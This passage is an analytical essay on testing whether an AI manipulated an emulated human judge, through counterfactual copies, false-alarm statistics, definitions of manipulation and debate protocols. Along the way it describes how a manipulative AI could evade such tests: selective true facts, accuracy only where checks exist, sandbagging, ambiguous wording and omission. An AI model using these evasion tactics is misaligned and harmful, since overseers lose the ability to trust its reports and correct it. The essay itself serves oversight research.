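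The direction of a result can depend on what the control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Instead of talking to the AI, the control group read cards that also argued for one side. In the tests about health supplements, one version of the AI had a hidden goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics. People who talked to it were less likely to strengthen a preference they already had than people who read the cards. The AI may still have influenced them, and it might have looked quite effective compared with a control group that read nothing.

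The five comparisons narrow down what caused a change, but none of them shows whether it was manipulation. Running all five comparison groups and the exposed group, with 160 copies in each, takes 960 copies.

### A thousand copies of one person

If 950 out of 1,000 copies approve the grid plan, the engineer, as she was on the morning she was saved, is about 95% likely to approve it. This is one expert's opinion rather than a vote of 1,000 experts, because the copies all share her training, habits and blind spots. Running more copies would estimate her chance of approving more precisely, but would give no information about anyone else.

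Comparing copies of one person can show the AI's effect on that person but not the average effect across people, which is the reverse of the usual problem in experiments on people. The overseers should run many copies of this engineer to find out whether the AI's pages influenced her verdict. They need to test different people to find out whether engineers in general would react the same way, or whether it is safe to show the pages to the twelve living members of the utility's board.

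Suppose the amount by which the pages raise approval varies across engineers, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The overseers run 1,000 copies of one engineer, show the pages to half of them, and use the result to estimate the average effect on all engineers. Their estimate will typically be off by about 10 points, and nearly all of that error arises because she may not be typical. Even running a million copies of her would barely reduce it. If they instead run 100 copies of each of ten engineers, the typical error falls to about 4 points.

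There is good evidence that people vary. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons of belief and behaviour outcomes. Those participants were recruited online from the general public, so grid engineers may well differ less from each other. But the AI may choose its arguments to suit the engineer it expects to face, which would make the pages unusually effective on her.

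### Asking many questions

The overseers will want to ask the engineer about more than approval, such as whether the backup controller is reliable, whether she trusts the AI, and how likely she thinks a cyberattack is. If they test each question at the 5% significance level, each has a 5% chance of showing an effect when there is none. With twenty independent questions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

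Hackenburg and colleagues faced this problem when they compared each human persuader with the AI. In one analysis, 3 of their 318 estimates placed a human above the AI at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 16 such results on average, so the three were no evidence that a few people were more persuasive than the AI.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted false-positive rate among the questions. With twenty questions and a 5% total, a difference on any one question has to be significant at the 0.25% level, and detecting a rise from 30% to 45% takes about 304 copies per group instead of 160. Both Anthropic and Akbulut and colleagues corrected their results for multiple tests. The overseers also have to count the comparison groups, since five groups and twenty questions make a hundred comparisons.

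Because copying is easy, overseers may be tempted to keep adding groups of 160 copies if the first 160 show no difference, until a difference appears. Stopping at the first positive result raises the false alarm rate above 5%, unless they planned for repeated looks from the start. With 100,000 copies per group, even an effect of less than one percentage point will usually be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the overseers should decide beforehand how large an effect must be to matter.

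### Influence that the test misses

The AI's pages might leave the engineer's view of the grid plan unchanged but persuade her of something else. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Comparing users' beliefs about sinus treatments would have revealed nothing wrong. The forty pages could also make the engineer trust the AI more on every subject, and a question about the grid software might not reveal it.

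Resetting the copy erases much of this hidden influence. The influence matters mostly when the copy leaves notes, explains her verdict to others, or stands in for living people who will read the same pages. In those cases the overseers need to ask extra questions. Asking one copy all of them is risky, because each question may change her answer to the next. The overseers could use separate copies for each question, but twenty questions would take 6,400 copies, even with only 160 in each of the two groups and before any correction for false alarms.

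Some influence may also appear only after the run ends. The engineer might refuse the plan at four o'clock, think over a doubt that the pages raised, and accept the plan by the end of the week. This wouldn't affect her verdict, since the copy who gave it no longer exists, but it would matter if the overseers were using her to predict how the pages will affect the utility's board. Evidence from people suggests that persuasion usually fades. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later. But a few people can become more convinced even while the average effect shrinks. The overseers could keep some copies from both groups running for a simulated week, though this would take much more computation.

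Running copies for longer might also reveal the opposite problem. A judge who answers right after reading may be most persuaded then, and might have changed her mind after a night's sleep.

Opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose the approval rate is 30% in both groups. The pages may have changed no verdicts, or they may have turned every approval into a refusal and an equal number of refusals into approvals. We can't tell which happened from the group totals. Even if the rate rises from 30% to 45%, the pages could have moved anywhere from 15% to 45% of copies from refusal to approval, and up to 30% the other way.

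A finer scale lets the overseers see whether verdicts spread out. Hewitt and colleagues reported how far individuals moved as well as how the average changed. On American political questions, the typical participant shifted by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Part of that shift is surely noise, because people seldom give exactly the same answer twice. Opinions also spread out slightly after participants talked with a chatbot, though not significantly more than in the control group. When citizens deliberated in groups, by contrast, their opinions had drawn closer together.

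If the emulation's random numbers can be replayed, the overseers can also match each exposed copy with an unexposed copy given the same random sequence. This would show them individual verdicts changing in both directions. But the two copies would probably diverge soon after one of them started reading, so some verdicts would change whatever the text said. The overseers would have to count how many verdicts change when copies read neutral pages, and subtract that number.

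The AI can also succeed by keeping the engineer from changing her mind. Suppose the overseers saved her when she already leaned towards new software, so that 70% of copies approve immediately. If the copies spent two hours thinking alone, some would notice that the backup controller starts too late, and only 40% would still approve. If they instead spend those two hours reading accurate and interesting pages from the AI about something else, 70% approve at the end. Comparing these readers with copies that answered immediately would show no effect, and neither would asking the readers before and after. Comparing them with copies that thought alone would show that the pages raised approval by 30 percentage points, and 40 copies per group would be enough to detect the difference.

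## Deciding whether a changed judgment was manipulated

Suppose the counterfactual test shows that the AI's forty pages raised the engineer's approval rate from 30% to 45%. The pages influenced her, but that doesn't prove manipulation. The overseers would see the same figures if the pages had correctly pointed out a dangerous fault in the old software and some copies had weighed it and changed their minds.

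A judgment can also change because of a good reason and a trick combined. Page four might describe a real fault and page five might flatter the engineer, and a copy of her might approve only because she read both.

Searching the text for manipulative language isn't enough to tell whether the judge was manipulated either. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tried four automated methods of detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on 1,035 conversations, and none reliably predicted how far the participants' beliefs had moved. Some manipulative text has no measurable effect, and subtle steering can change people's beliefs a lot without triggering a detector. The overseers need to know both how much the pages changed her verdict and how they changed it.

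### What makes influence manipulative

On one common account, manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) traces this idea to the philosopher Joseph Raz and notes that it is hard to say what counts as bypassing. Treating manipulation as trickery leaves out charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

The account can also classify too much as manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and that this is unlikely to be manipulation. If a colleague tells the engineer that a substation is offline, she simply believes him. An emulation would let the overseers record every simulated neuron while she reads, but they would still have to decide which activity counts as reasoning.

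Some definitions of manipulation also require secrecy. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion by language models, defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts secrecy as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against relying on it, because a guilt trip can work without being hidden.

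A different account of manipulation compares the judge's conclusion with the one she would have reached by deliberating alone. This suits an emulated judge, because the overseers can run copies that think about the plan for two hours without the AI. But the test would wrongly flag a judge who changed her mind because the AI reported a real fault that she would never have found by herself. An alternative is to compare her conclusion with the one she would reach given unlimited time, all the facts and trustworthy company, but the overseers cannot run that comparison.

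On the last account, the test is whether the engineer would reject the change if she learned how it came about. Jones and Bergen explain that a person who changes her mind through rational persuasion understands why and endorses her new belief, whereas a manipulated person feels "played". In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) similarly separate permissible preference change from manipulation, and stress people's preferences about their own preferences. The engineer might be happy to become less cautious about new equipment because of its safety record, but not because an AI wore her down.

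The judge's reaction to the process would depend on how the overseers described it. If they told her that the AI had tested 500 drafts on a model of her and sent the most convincing, she might feel manipulated even if that draft was simply the clearest. A more thorough manipulator could also change her standards for judging influence, so that she approved of what it had done.

These accounts disagree about ordinary cases, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that there may be no clear line between what is manipulation and what isn't. Their example is the selective use of facts, which is also the easiest way for an AI to write forty misleading pages without stating anything false.

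### Christiano and Dai on detecting slow conversion

Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Wei Dai discussed the problem in an online exchange about a story Christiano had written, in which AI systems outgrow people's ability to check them. Dai asked what would protect people in that world from AI-powered propaganda. Part of Christiano's answer was that automated systems would look at most messages before he did and tell him what effect each was meant to have.

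Dai doubted that a filter could stop a patient attacker. An attacker could tell an AI assistant to talk with Christiano, for years if necessary, to maximise the chance that he adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends, while avoiding anything a filter would flag. The filter would have to distinguish these conversations from ordinary discussions about morality. Dai guessed that it might model what an uncompromised person would naturally say and flag departures. But people change their minds, so moral progress would then depend on which changes the filter predicted and let through.

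Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects instead of guessing whether its sender was malicious. He suggested measuring how far the message leads someone away from idealized deliberation. He thought that recognising a harmful message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one it expects to manipulate best, an equally sophisticated defender will also expect that message to manipulate.

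Dai asked how an AI would compute a departure from idealized deliberation. He feared an attack that would imitate a normal conversation about philosophy and might instil a false belief that neither the victim nor the victim's AI could recognise as false.

Christiano answered with a simple case in which a person reads a message from an attacker. X is the judgment she would reach after ideal deliberation, and X′ is the judgment she actually reaches after reading the message. Her own AI uses the message and X′ to make its best guess, X″, about X. If her AI has all the attacker's knowledge, the attacker can't predictably push X″ in a chosen direction, because her AI has already allowed for the attempt. If the message predictably shifts X′, her AI also treats X′ as weaker evidence about X.

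Suppose half of all grid plans are safe, and without the AI's pages the engineer approves 90% of safe plans and 20% of unsafe ones. A plan she approves then has an 82% chance of being safe. If pages like these lead her to approve 95% of safe plans and 85% of unsafe ones, that chance is only 53%. Overseers who knew these rates could largely ignore any approval she gave after reading such pages, even if they never found out how the pages misled her.

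Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a definition of the ideal deliberation, and he described an attack that would be harder to catch than the simple case. The attacker considers several messages a person might plausibly send and chooses the one that best promotes its conclusion. The defender can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but it hasn't seen the alternatives, so it may not know whether a message is suspiciously persuasive or whether a reasonable person ought to find it persuasive. Christiano expected the defender to notice, after a few such messages, that the errors were consistently in the same direction. He thought the difficulty arises only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't.

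They seem to disagree mainly about whether a defender will be as capable as the attacker. The overseers want an emulated judge partly because they can't assume the defender will be. Resets let them measure a message's effect without predicting it, which makes up for some of the difference in capability. If they had also saved the AI's state before it wrote the forty pages, they could make it write fifty more versions and see whether the one it sent was unusually persuasive. Christiano did not propose this extension of his example. The test fails if the AI makes all fifty versions equally manipulative.

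### Definitions based on cause and effect

Computer scientists have tried to make the distinction precise by tracing the paths through which an influence works. *Agent Incentives* (2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In one example, a system shows someone political or apolitical posts, which affect his clicks both directly and by changing his opinions. Researchers can use the diagram to define how often he would click if he held the opinions he would have formed after seeing apolitical posts.

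The same idea could separate the effect of the engineer's trust in the AI from the other effects of the forty pages. Let d₁ be the AI's pages and d₀ neutral pages of the same length. Let T(d) be her trust in the AI after reading text d, and Y(d, t) her approval rate if she reads text d while her trust is t. The total effect of the pages is

Y(d₁, T(d₁)) − Y(d₀, T(d₀))

and the part that works by changing her trust is

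Y(d₁, T(d₁)) − Y(d₁, T(d₀)).

Suppose the judge approves 45% of the time after reading the AI's pages and 32% after reading neutral ones. If the overseers could give her the AI's pages while keeping her trust where the neutral pages would have left it, she might approve 38% of the time. Seven points of the 13-point difference would then come from increased trust.

Nobody can hold a living person's trust fixed while she reads. The overseers might be able to do this with an emulation, but only if they knew which parts of the simulated brain to keep unchanged. The formula also doesn't determine whether the seven points are manipulation. It is reasonable for her to trust the AI more if she checked difficult calculations in its pages and found them correct, but not if the pages merely praise her.

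Other researchers look at what the AI gains. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It uses causal influence diagrams to analyze whether changing a person would help a system achieve its objective. For instance, a recommender system might have an incentive to make its users more predictable.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a way to remove such incentives. In its simplest example, an agent can take a long path for a small reward or a short one for a big reward, but someone is standing on the short path. An agent that maximises reward pushes him into the river. The proposed objective calculates the reward as if he had stayed on the path, so pushing him gains the agent nothing and it takes the long path. Developers could similarly reward an AI for the verdict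 the engineer would have given if her trust and preferences had stayed the same. The AI would then have no reason to change them deliberately, though it might still do so by accident.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. One measure it suggests is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no verdict, this is the difference between the approval rates, here 0.15. A limit of 0.10 would flag the forty pages, but also an honest report of a serious fault. And it would allow a manipulative text that raised approval from 48% to 52%, enough to reverse a majority decision.

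*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems that deal with people will affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. It therefore argues against developers leaving human preferences out of their models, even though that might seem safer.

### Further tests on fresh copies

Resets let overseers run more tests after they find a difference. Researchers have tried or proposed versions of several of these tests for living people, but using them together on copies of one emulated judge seems to be a new extrapolation.

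If the AI can convince the engineer of anything, her verdict is not evidence of whether the plan is safe. To check for this, the overseers could ask the AI to persuade one group of fresh copies of her that the plan is safe and another group that it is dangerous.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on living people in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In their first study, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards and argued either for or against the theory. Belief rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than those against, so the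 overseers shouldn't rely on the engineer's opinion of how well the AI argued.

Some results suggested that truth helps persuasion. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against it, and rose by that much in 8% of those who heard the case for it. When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments, it still reduced belief by 11.2 points but raised it by only 4.8. The increase was smaller partly because the model sometimes began arguing for a conspiracy and ended up arguing against it.

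Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes a measure called "asymmetric persuasion", which compares how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole oversight methods, scoring each by how much it favours truth-telling over deception.

Both measures need questions with known answers, but nobody knows yet whether the grid plan is safe. If the evidence is balanced, even a reasonable judge will lean towards whichever side she has heard. The test can show that the AI can mislead the engineer, but not that the original forty pages did.

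Comparing the pages with a plain restatement of the facts can reveal how much of their effect depends on rhetoric. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In the study, persuaders tried to win a target over to one of three policy proposals. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 model did very well if it could see what the program knew and valued, but no better than chance if it had to find out. With human targets, o3 outperformed human persuaders. The researchers suggest that rhetoric may explain the difference, since it could sway people but not the program.

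The same experiment also shows the test's main weakness. The target would choose the persuader's proposal if it learned two particular facts, but a different one if it knew everything. So o3 could lead a perfectly rational program to the wrong choice just by choosing which facts to reveal. A plain restatement of the forty pages would keep any such slant unless somebody added the missing facts. Costello and colleagues found that even their accurate-arguments version of GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracies, apparently by paltering, or presenting true facts in misleading ways. Removing rhetoric can also remove useful emphasis. If the AI put a warning about the backup controller in capital letters, the engineer might miss it in a restatement.

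The overseers could also tell fresh copies of the judge what trick they suspect before showing them the pages. For example, they could warn them that "page nine makes a long argument just before the weakest step, so that you will be tired when you reach it". If the pages no longer have their effect, the trick may have been responsible. This test follows from the view that a manipulated person would reject the change if she knew its cause. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a related idea to living people, with an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a language model's messages.

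But a warning can also make her distrust good arguments. Costello and colleagues used an AI to persuade people towards conspiracy theories, then told them it had misled them and had another AI correct the false claims. In the first study, belief then fell by 17.7 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. This is welcome if the theories are false, but the debriefing did more than cancel the persuasion. The overseers should give the same kind of warning about some texts they know to be honest. If the engineer abandons those conclusions just as readily, the warning is making her distrust arguments whether or not they are honest.

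Long reflection gives the judge a chance to find the problem herself. The overseers could let exposed and unexposed copies think alone for a simulated week before giving a verdict. This would be a limited, practical version of Christiano's ideal deliberation, though he didn't propose it as a test. If the exposed copies return to the 30% approval rate, the pages probably swayed them through something that careful thought could undo, such as fatigue or a weak argument.

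Other results would be harder to interpret. If the groups still disagree, the pages may contain an important truth that the unexposed copies never discovered, or a false claim that can't be detected by thinking alone. Time alone may also entrench a mistake, because people's attitudes tend to become more extreme as they dwell on them. With 160 copies in each group, the week-long test would require about six years of simulated experience in total.

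The last test doesn't require a definition of manipulation. The overseers add questions about grid control to which they already know the answers, and see whether the exposed copies do worse than the unexposed ones. If the unexposed copies correctly answered that the safety switches act within four seconds, while most of the exposed copies answered ten, the overseers would learn what false belief the pages had created. Forethought suggests a similar experiment on people who have discussed related topics with an AI. If they become systematically worse at answering, the AI may be systematically misleading them.

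A careful manipulator would be accurate about everything the overseers could check and misleading only about the rest. It would know which facts are in standard manuals, so the best questions would rely on measurements it has never seen. Moral and philosophical questions may have no agreed answers. Another Forethought article, *Project ideas* (2024), suggests that ways of reasoning that work where the truth is known may also help where it isn't. That seems plausible for spotting circular arguments, but less so for errors that arise only in philosophy.

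### Davidson's proposal to label manipulation techniques

Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes using AI to find manipulation techniques before a deployed system uses them. A "persuader-AI" first learns, in a secure environment, to convince people of statements that researchers know to be true or false. An "analyser-AI" studies the conversations and describes the techniques in terms people can understand. Researchers then train more limited "detector-AIs" to recognise these techniques and warn people about them.

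The persuader then tries again on people who have the detector's help. This pushes it to find new techniques, and the process repeats until it finds no more. Only the detector goes into use. The deployed AI gets no training in manipulation and doesn't know which techniques the researchers discovered, so Davidson hopes the detector will stay ahead of it.

The labels would be more informative than a simple warning. For example, a detector might report that an argument of a certain kind is three times as likely to come from a deceptive AI as from a truthful one in similar contexts. The process can also identify techniques that work much better when arguing for truths than for falsehoods, and developers could train AIs to prefer them.

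Davidson lists many drawbacks of the method. It won't scale to superintelligent AI, and some techniques may be beyond human understanding. An AI may use a trick in real work that never came up in testing, especially when advising on subjects people know little about. A misaligned persuader might deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do. Experiments with people take time that a laboratory may not have, and a leak could let others misuse powerful techniques before anyone has a defence.

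Checking conversations for manipulative techniques also misses manipulation by omission. An AI that wants to undermine a group can avoid saying anything good about it, without any one message being manipulative. Researchers would have to compare many of its answers to notice the pattern.

Emulated judges could make the experiments faster, because copies can run in parallel. They would also let the persuader practise on the same person who will later judge the deployed AI. Davidson wanted to test the people who oversee AI, to catch techniques specific to their work. For a judge with a fixed saved state, the results of such tests would be a detailed guide to her weaknesses, and a leak would be worse.

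### Why most flags may be false alarms

Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. If 10 of an AI's 1,000 messages are manipulative, a test that catches 90% of the manipulative messages but also flags 20% of the honest ones would flag 9 manipulative messages and 198 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 9 | 1 | 10 |
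| Honest | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 207 | 793 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 207 flags, or about 4%, are right, because there are 99 honest messages for every manipulative one. A label like the one Davidson describes has the same problem. If a technique is three times as common in manipulative messages as in honest ones, finding it in a message raises the chance that the message is manipulative from 1% to only about 3%.

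The test is still useful for deciding which messages to examine, since an unflagged message has only about a one in 800 chance of being manipulative. The overseers could give the 207 flagged messages a second test with the same accuracy. If the two tests made independent mistakes, about 48 messages would fail both, 8 of them manipulative. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because an honest message with a passionate style might lose much of its effect in a plain restatement and also look suspicious to a detector.

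A single test that catches 90% of manipulative messages could flag at most about 0.9% of honest ones if half its flags are to be right. Whether the overseers need that much accuracy depends on the decision. They might be willing to spend a week on each of 198 false alarms to catch 9 manipulative messages about a national power grid, but they would probably start ignoring the flags if the messages were routine advice.

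The overseers also need a basis for the 90% figure. If they measured it on known manipulation techniques, it may be far too high for an AI that has worked out what the test detects.

Random checks also have trouble catching rare manipulation. Davidson suggests investigating 100 randomly chosen accusations of manipulation in depth. If 1% of all accusations involve real manipulation, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If only one in a thousand does, the chance falls to about 10%. An AI that saved its manipulation for a few important decisions would probably escape detection.

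### The sincere but mistaken persuader

Suppose the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. It took the ten-second figure for the safety switches from an outdated manual, so it believes its plan is safe, and it explains its reasons as clearly as it can. The engineer approves the plan, and the first time the main control system fails, a region loses power.

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether this counts. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, which excludes an honest mistake. The definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* doesn't require intent and can cover an AI that leaves someone with a faulty mental state. The paper concedes that this may be too broad, because it also seems to cover jokes and plot twists. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out that rational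 persuasion can cause harm too, for example when people don't have all the important information.

No test of intent will catch the sincere AI, because it has no bad intent to find. Davidson describes one such test, cross-examination, for an AI that writes code. Overseers restart a copy of the AI from just before it wrote suspicious code, and change the surrounding program so that the AI's stated reason for the code no longer applies. If the copy writes the same code anyway, the AI was probably lying about its reason. The sincere AI would pass this test, because if the overseers corrected the switching time in the manual, it would change its plan, as an honest adviser should. Reading its internal beliefs would only confirm that it believed what it wrote.

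An AI's honest mistakes may be as convincing as its deliberate attempts to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) showed 14 AI judges incorrect answers with different kinds of explanation. On average, an ordinary plausible explanation made the judges 12.7 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer, and a deliberately persuasive one made them 12.5 points less likely. With a plausible explanation, judges accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Human judges may react differently.

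An AI could also become misleading without anyone planning it. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes warns that training on simple customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. Such a system might lead the engineer to the wrong verdict even if every search for a hidden plan found nothing.

Tests of her accuracy are more likely to work. A question about switching times would reveal the false belief whatever the AI's motives, provided the overseers knew the right answer and thought to ask. They could also check the AI's main factual claims against the equipment before showing her the pages. If they find an error, intent matters again, because an honest mistake may need only a corrected manual, but a deliberate one casts doubt on everything else the AI has written.

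## Running a debate before a judge that is reset

A question about switching times exposes the engineer's false belief only if somebody thinks to ask it. In a debate, a second AI has a reason to raise it. Two AIs argue against each other before a weaker judge who picks the winner, so each gains by pointing out the other's mistakes. If the AI that recommends the grid plan relies on the ten-second figure, its opponent can win by showing the engineer that the switches act within four seconds.

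### The game and its theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two AIs see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one AI gains, the other loses. Both AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a wrong one.

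"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows only this line of argument, so the judge never hears about beaches or hotels. A good debater chooses the line most likely to win, so the result of one line is evidence of how the others would have gone, much as a single game of Go is evidence of which player is stronger.

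The method rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honest answers should win when both sides play well. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as one to test by experiment, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

They also proved a result about an idealised judge, a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. If one AI gives this judge an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two AIs debate perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class computer scientists believe is much larger. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and does not cover human judges.

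In a small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, accuracy rose to 88.9%. It rose only to 74.4% when the second program didn't have to name its false digit in advance.

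### A fresh judge for every debate

Suppose Bob argues honestly in nine debates and wins them all. By the tenth, a judge who remembers them may give him the benefit of the doubt, and he can use that trust to persuade her of a lie. If the overseers start an emulated judge from the same saved state for every debate, she has never heard of Bob. A living judge might recognise his style even if the overseers swapped the debaters' names at random.

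The debaters may remember the engineer from earlier debates, though. Irving and colleagues argue that knowledge of past debates doesn't change the best strategy, because the game is zero-sum. That holds for perfect play, but imperfect debaters could both get better at exploiting this engineer, who starts each debate with the same weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes models trained by debate with a fixed language-model judge.

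Irving and colleagues suggest that people may become better judges with practice, so the overseers should let the engineer practise on debates with known answers before they save the state she will be reset to.

### Changing what each copy hears

The AI that speaks first, or last, may have an advantage unrelated to the truth. One remedy in the 2018 paper is to hold two debates, with each AI opening one, and have the same person judge both. She then has twice as much to read, and she has already seen the arguments when the second debate begins. With an emulation, some copies can judge the debate Alice opens while others judge the one Bob opens.

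The overseers can't reverse the order of a finished transcript, because Bob's reply would come before the claim it answers. They could instead hold two separate debates, or have both AIs write each round at the same time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used simultaneous rounds and then swapped the order of the arguments within each round.

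Other copies of the engineer can hear only one side. Researchers often compare debate with this arrangement, called consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. For the grid plan, it would show how far each AI can shift the engineer's view when no one argues back. Each AI should write its statement for these copies separately from the debate, since a reply to an absent opponent would reveal that there was one.

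A large one-sided effect isn't surprising if the adviser is strong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier finding that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. The overseers learn more by comparing the one-sided verdict with the verdict after the full debate, because the difference shows how much the other AI's answers changed the verdict.

The overseers can also track the judge's opinion during the debate by asking for it after different statements, as Irving and colleagues suggest. If each new statement still swings her to the other side near the end, the debate isn't working. To keep her answers from affecting later ones, the overseers can save the judge after each statement, ask one copy for her verdict, end that copy, and continue with another copy that wasn't asked.

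The overseers could save computing time by running the engineer once through the first two statements, storing her state, and starting 160 copies from that point. All 160 would then share one reading of those statements, including any misunderstanding. To learn how the debate usually affects her, the overseers have to start most copies from the beginning.

### One debate in eight versions

Suppose Alice argues for the grid plan and Bob against it. The debate has four statements.

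1. Alice: the old software has a fault that could black out two regions, and the new software removes it.
2. Bob: the new backup waits six seconds, but the safety switches cut off a region after four.
3. Alice: the switches always take at least ten seconds to act.
4. Bob: page 212 of the switch test log records times under four seconds.

The overseers run eight groups of 160 copies, or 1,280 in total. The table gives three invented sets of results, each showing the percentage of copies that approve the plan.

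| What the copies heard | Verdict settles | Verdict swings | Verdict sticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Alice only | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| Bob only | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Statement 1 | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Statements 1 and 2 | 22% | 25% | 22% |
| Statements 1 to 3 | 45% | 70% | 86% |
| All four statements | 14% | 24% | 84% |
| A full debate that Bob opens | 16% | 68% | 85% |

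If the verdict settles, approval ends up at about 15% whichever AI opens. Alice can persuade most copies when she is alone, but few once Bob has answered her. The overseers would see this result if Bob's point were sound and the engineer understood it, but also if Bob were simply the better manipulator, so someone should still check page 212.

If the verdict swings, with approval at 24% when Bob speaks last and 68% when Alice does, the engineer is agreeing with whichever AI she heard most recently. The average of the two figures, 46%, would not represent her opinion. The overseers could allow more rounds to see whether her verdict settles, or record that the debate reached no result.

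Suppose Alice's third statement raises the engineer's approval from 22% to 86%, and Bob's test log then barely lowers it. Strong evidence could have that effect, but Alice offered none for her claim that the switches take ten seconds. The overseers can restore copies of the engineer saved after the second statement and give them different versions of the third. If a plain "the switches take ten seconds" raises approval only to 40%, most of the effect came from how Alice phrased the claim. The overseers can also show some copies the test log before Alice's claim. If approval stays near 20% in those copies, her statement may have worked partly by making the engineer dismiss whatever came next.

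### Judging a few statements at a time

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three at a time. In theory, a debate before such a judge can still settle any problem in PSPACE, provided the statements are not too long. Similarly, an amateur can referee a game of Go between professionals by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. But people find it unnatural to judge an argument a few statements at a time, and Irving and colleagues warn that human judges may make more mistakes this way.

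With an emulated engineer, the overseers could enforce the limit by resetting her every three statements. If Alice flatters or exhausts her in statement 5, the copy that judges statement 80 is unaffected.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate an idealised judge has to read. Alice writes down every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation is a circuit of s logic gates, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a million gates this is about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob disputes, one gives the output Alice claimed, and two give the inputs. The result depends on Bob being able to find the error.

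The timing conflict suits this method. Bob points to Alice's claim that the backup starts before the switches act. A fresh copy of the engineer can see that the claim is false from the two settings alone, six seconds for the backup and four for the switches.

Words are harder to check in isolation than numbers. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people over physics questions, in which dishonest debaters made ambiguous claims and later chose whichever meaning suited them. A judge who is reset is especially vulnerable to this. Alice could write that the backup "responds within four seconds", using "responds" to mean "sends a signal" in one part of the debate and "takes control" in another. Each copy of the judge would see only one use of the phrase and might reasonably accept it.

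Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to save the debater as well. Whenever Alice makes a statement, the overseers save a copy of her, and Bob can later ask that copy what she meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer to that dispute. If its answers are inconsistent, Bob can show them to the judge.

### Experiments with human judges

Some experiments with living judges use a new person for each debate, which is the nearest thing to a reset. Others have the same people judge several debates. Both give some idea of how well people judge debates.

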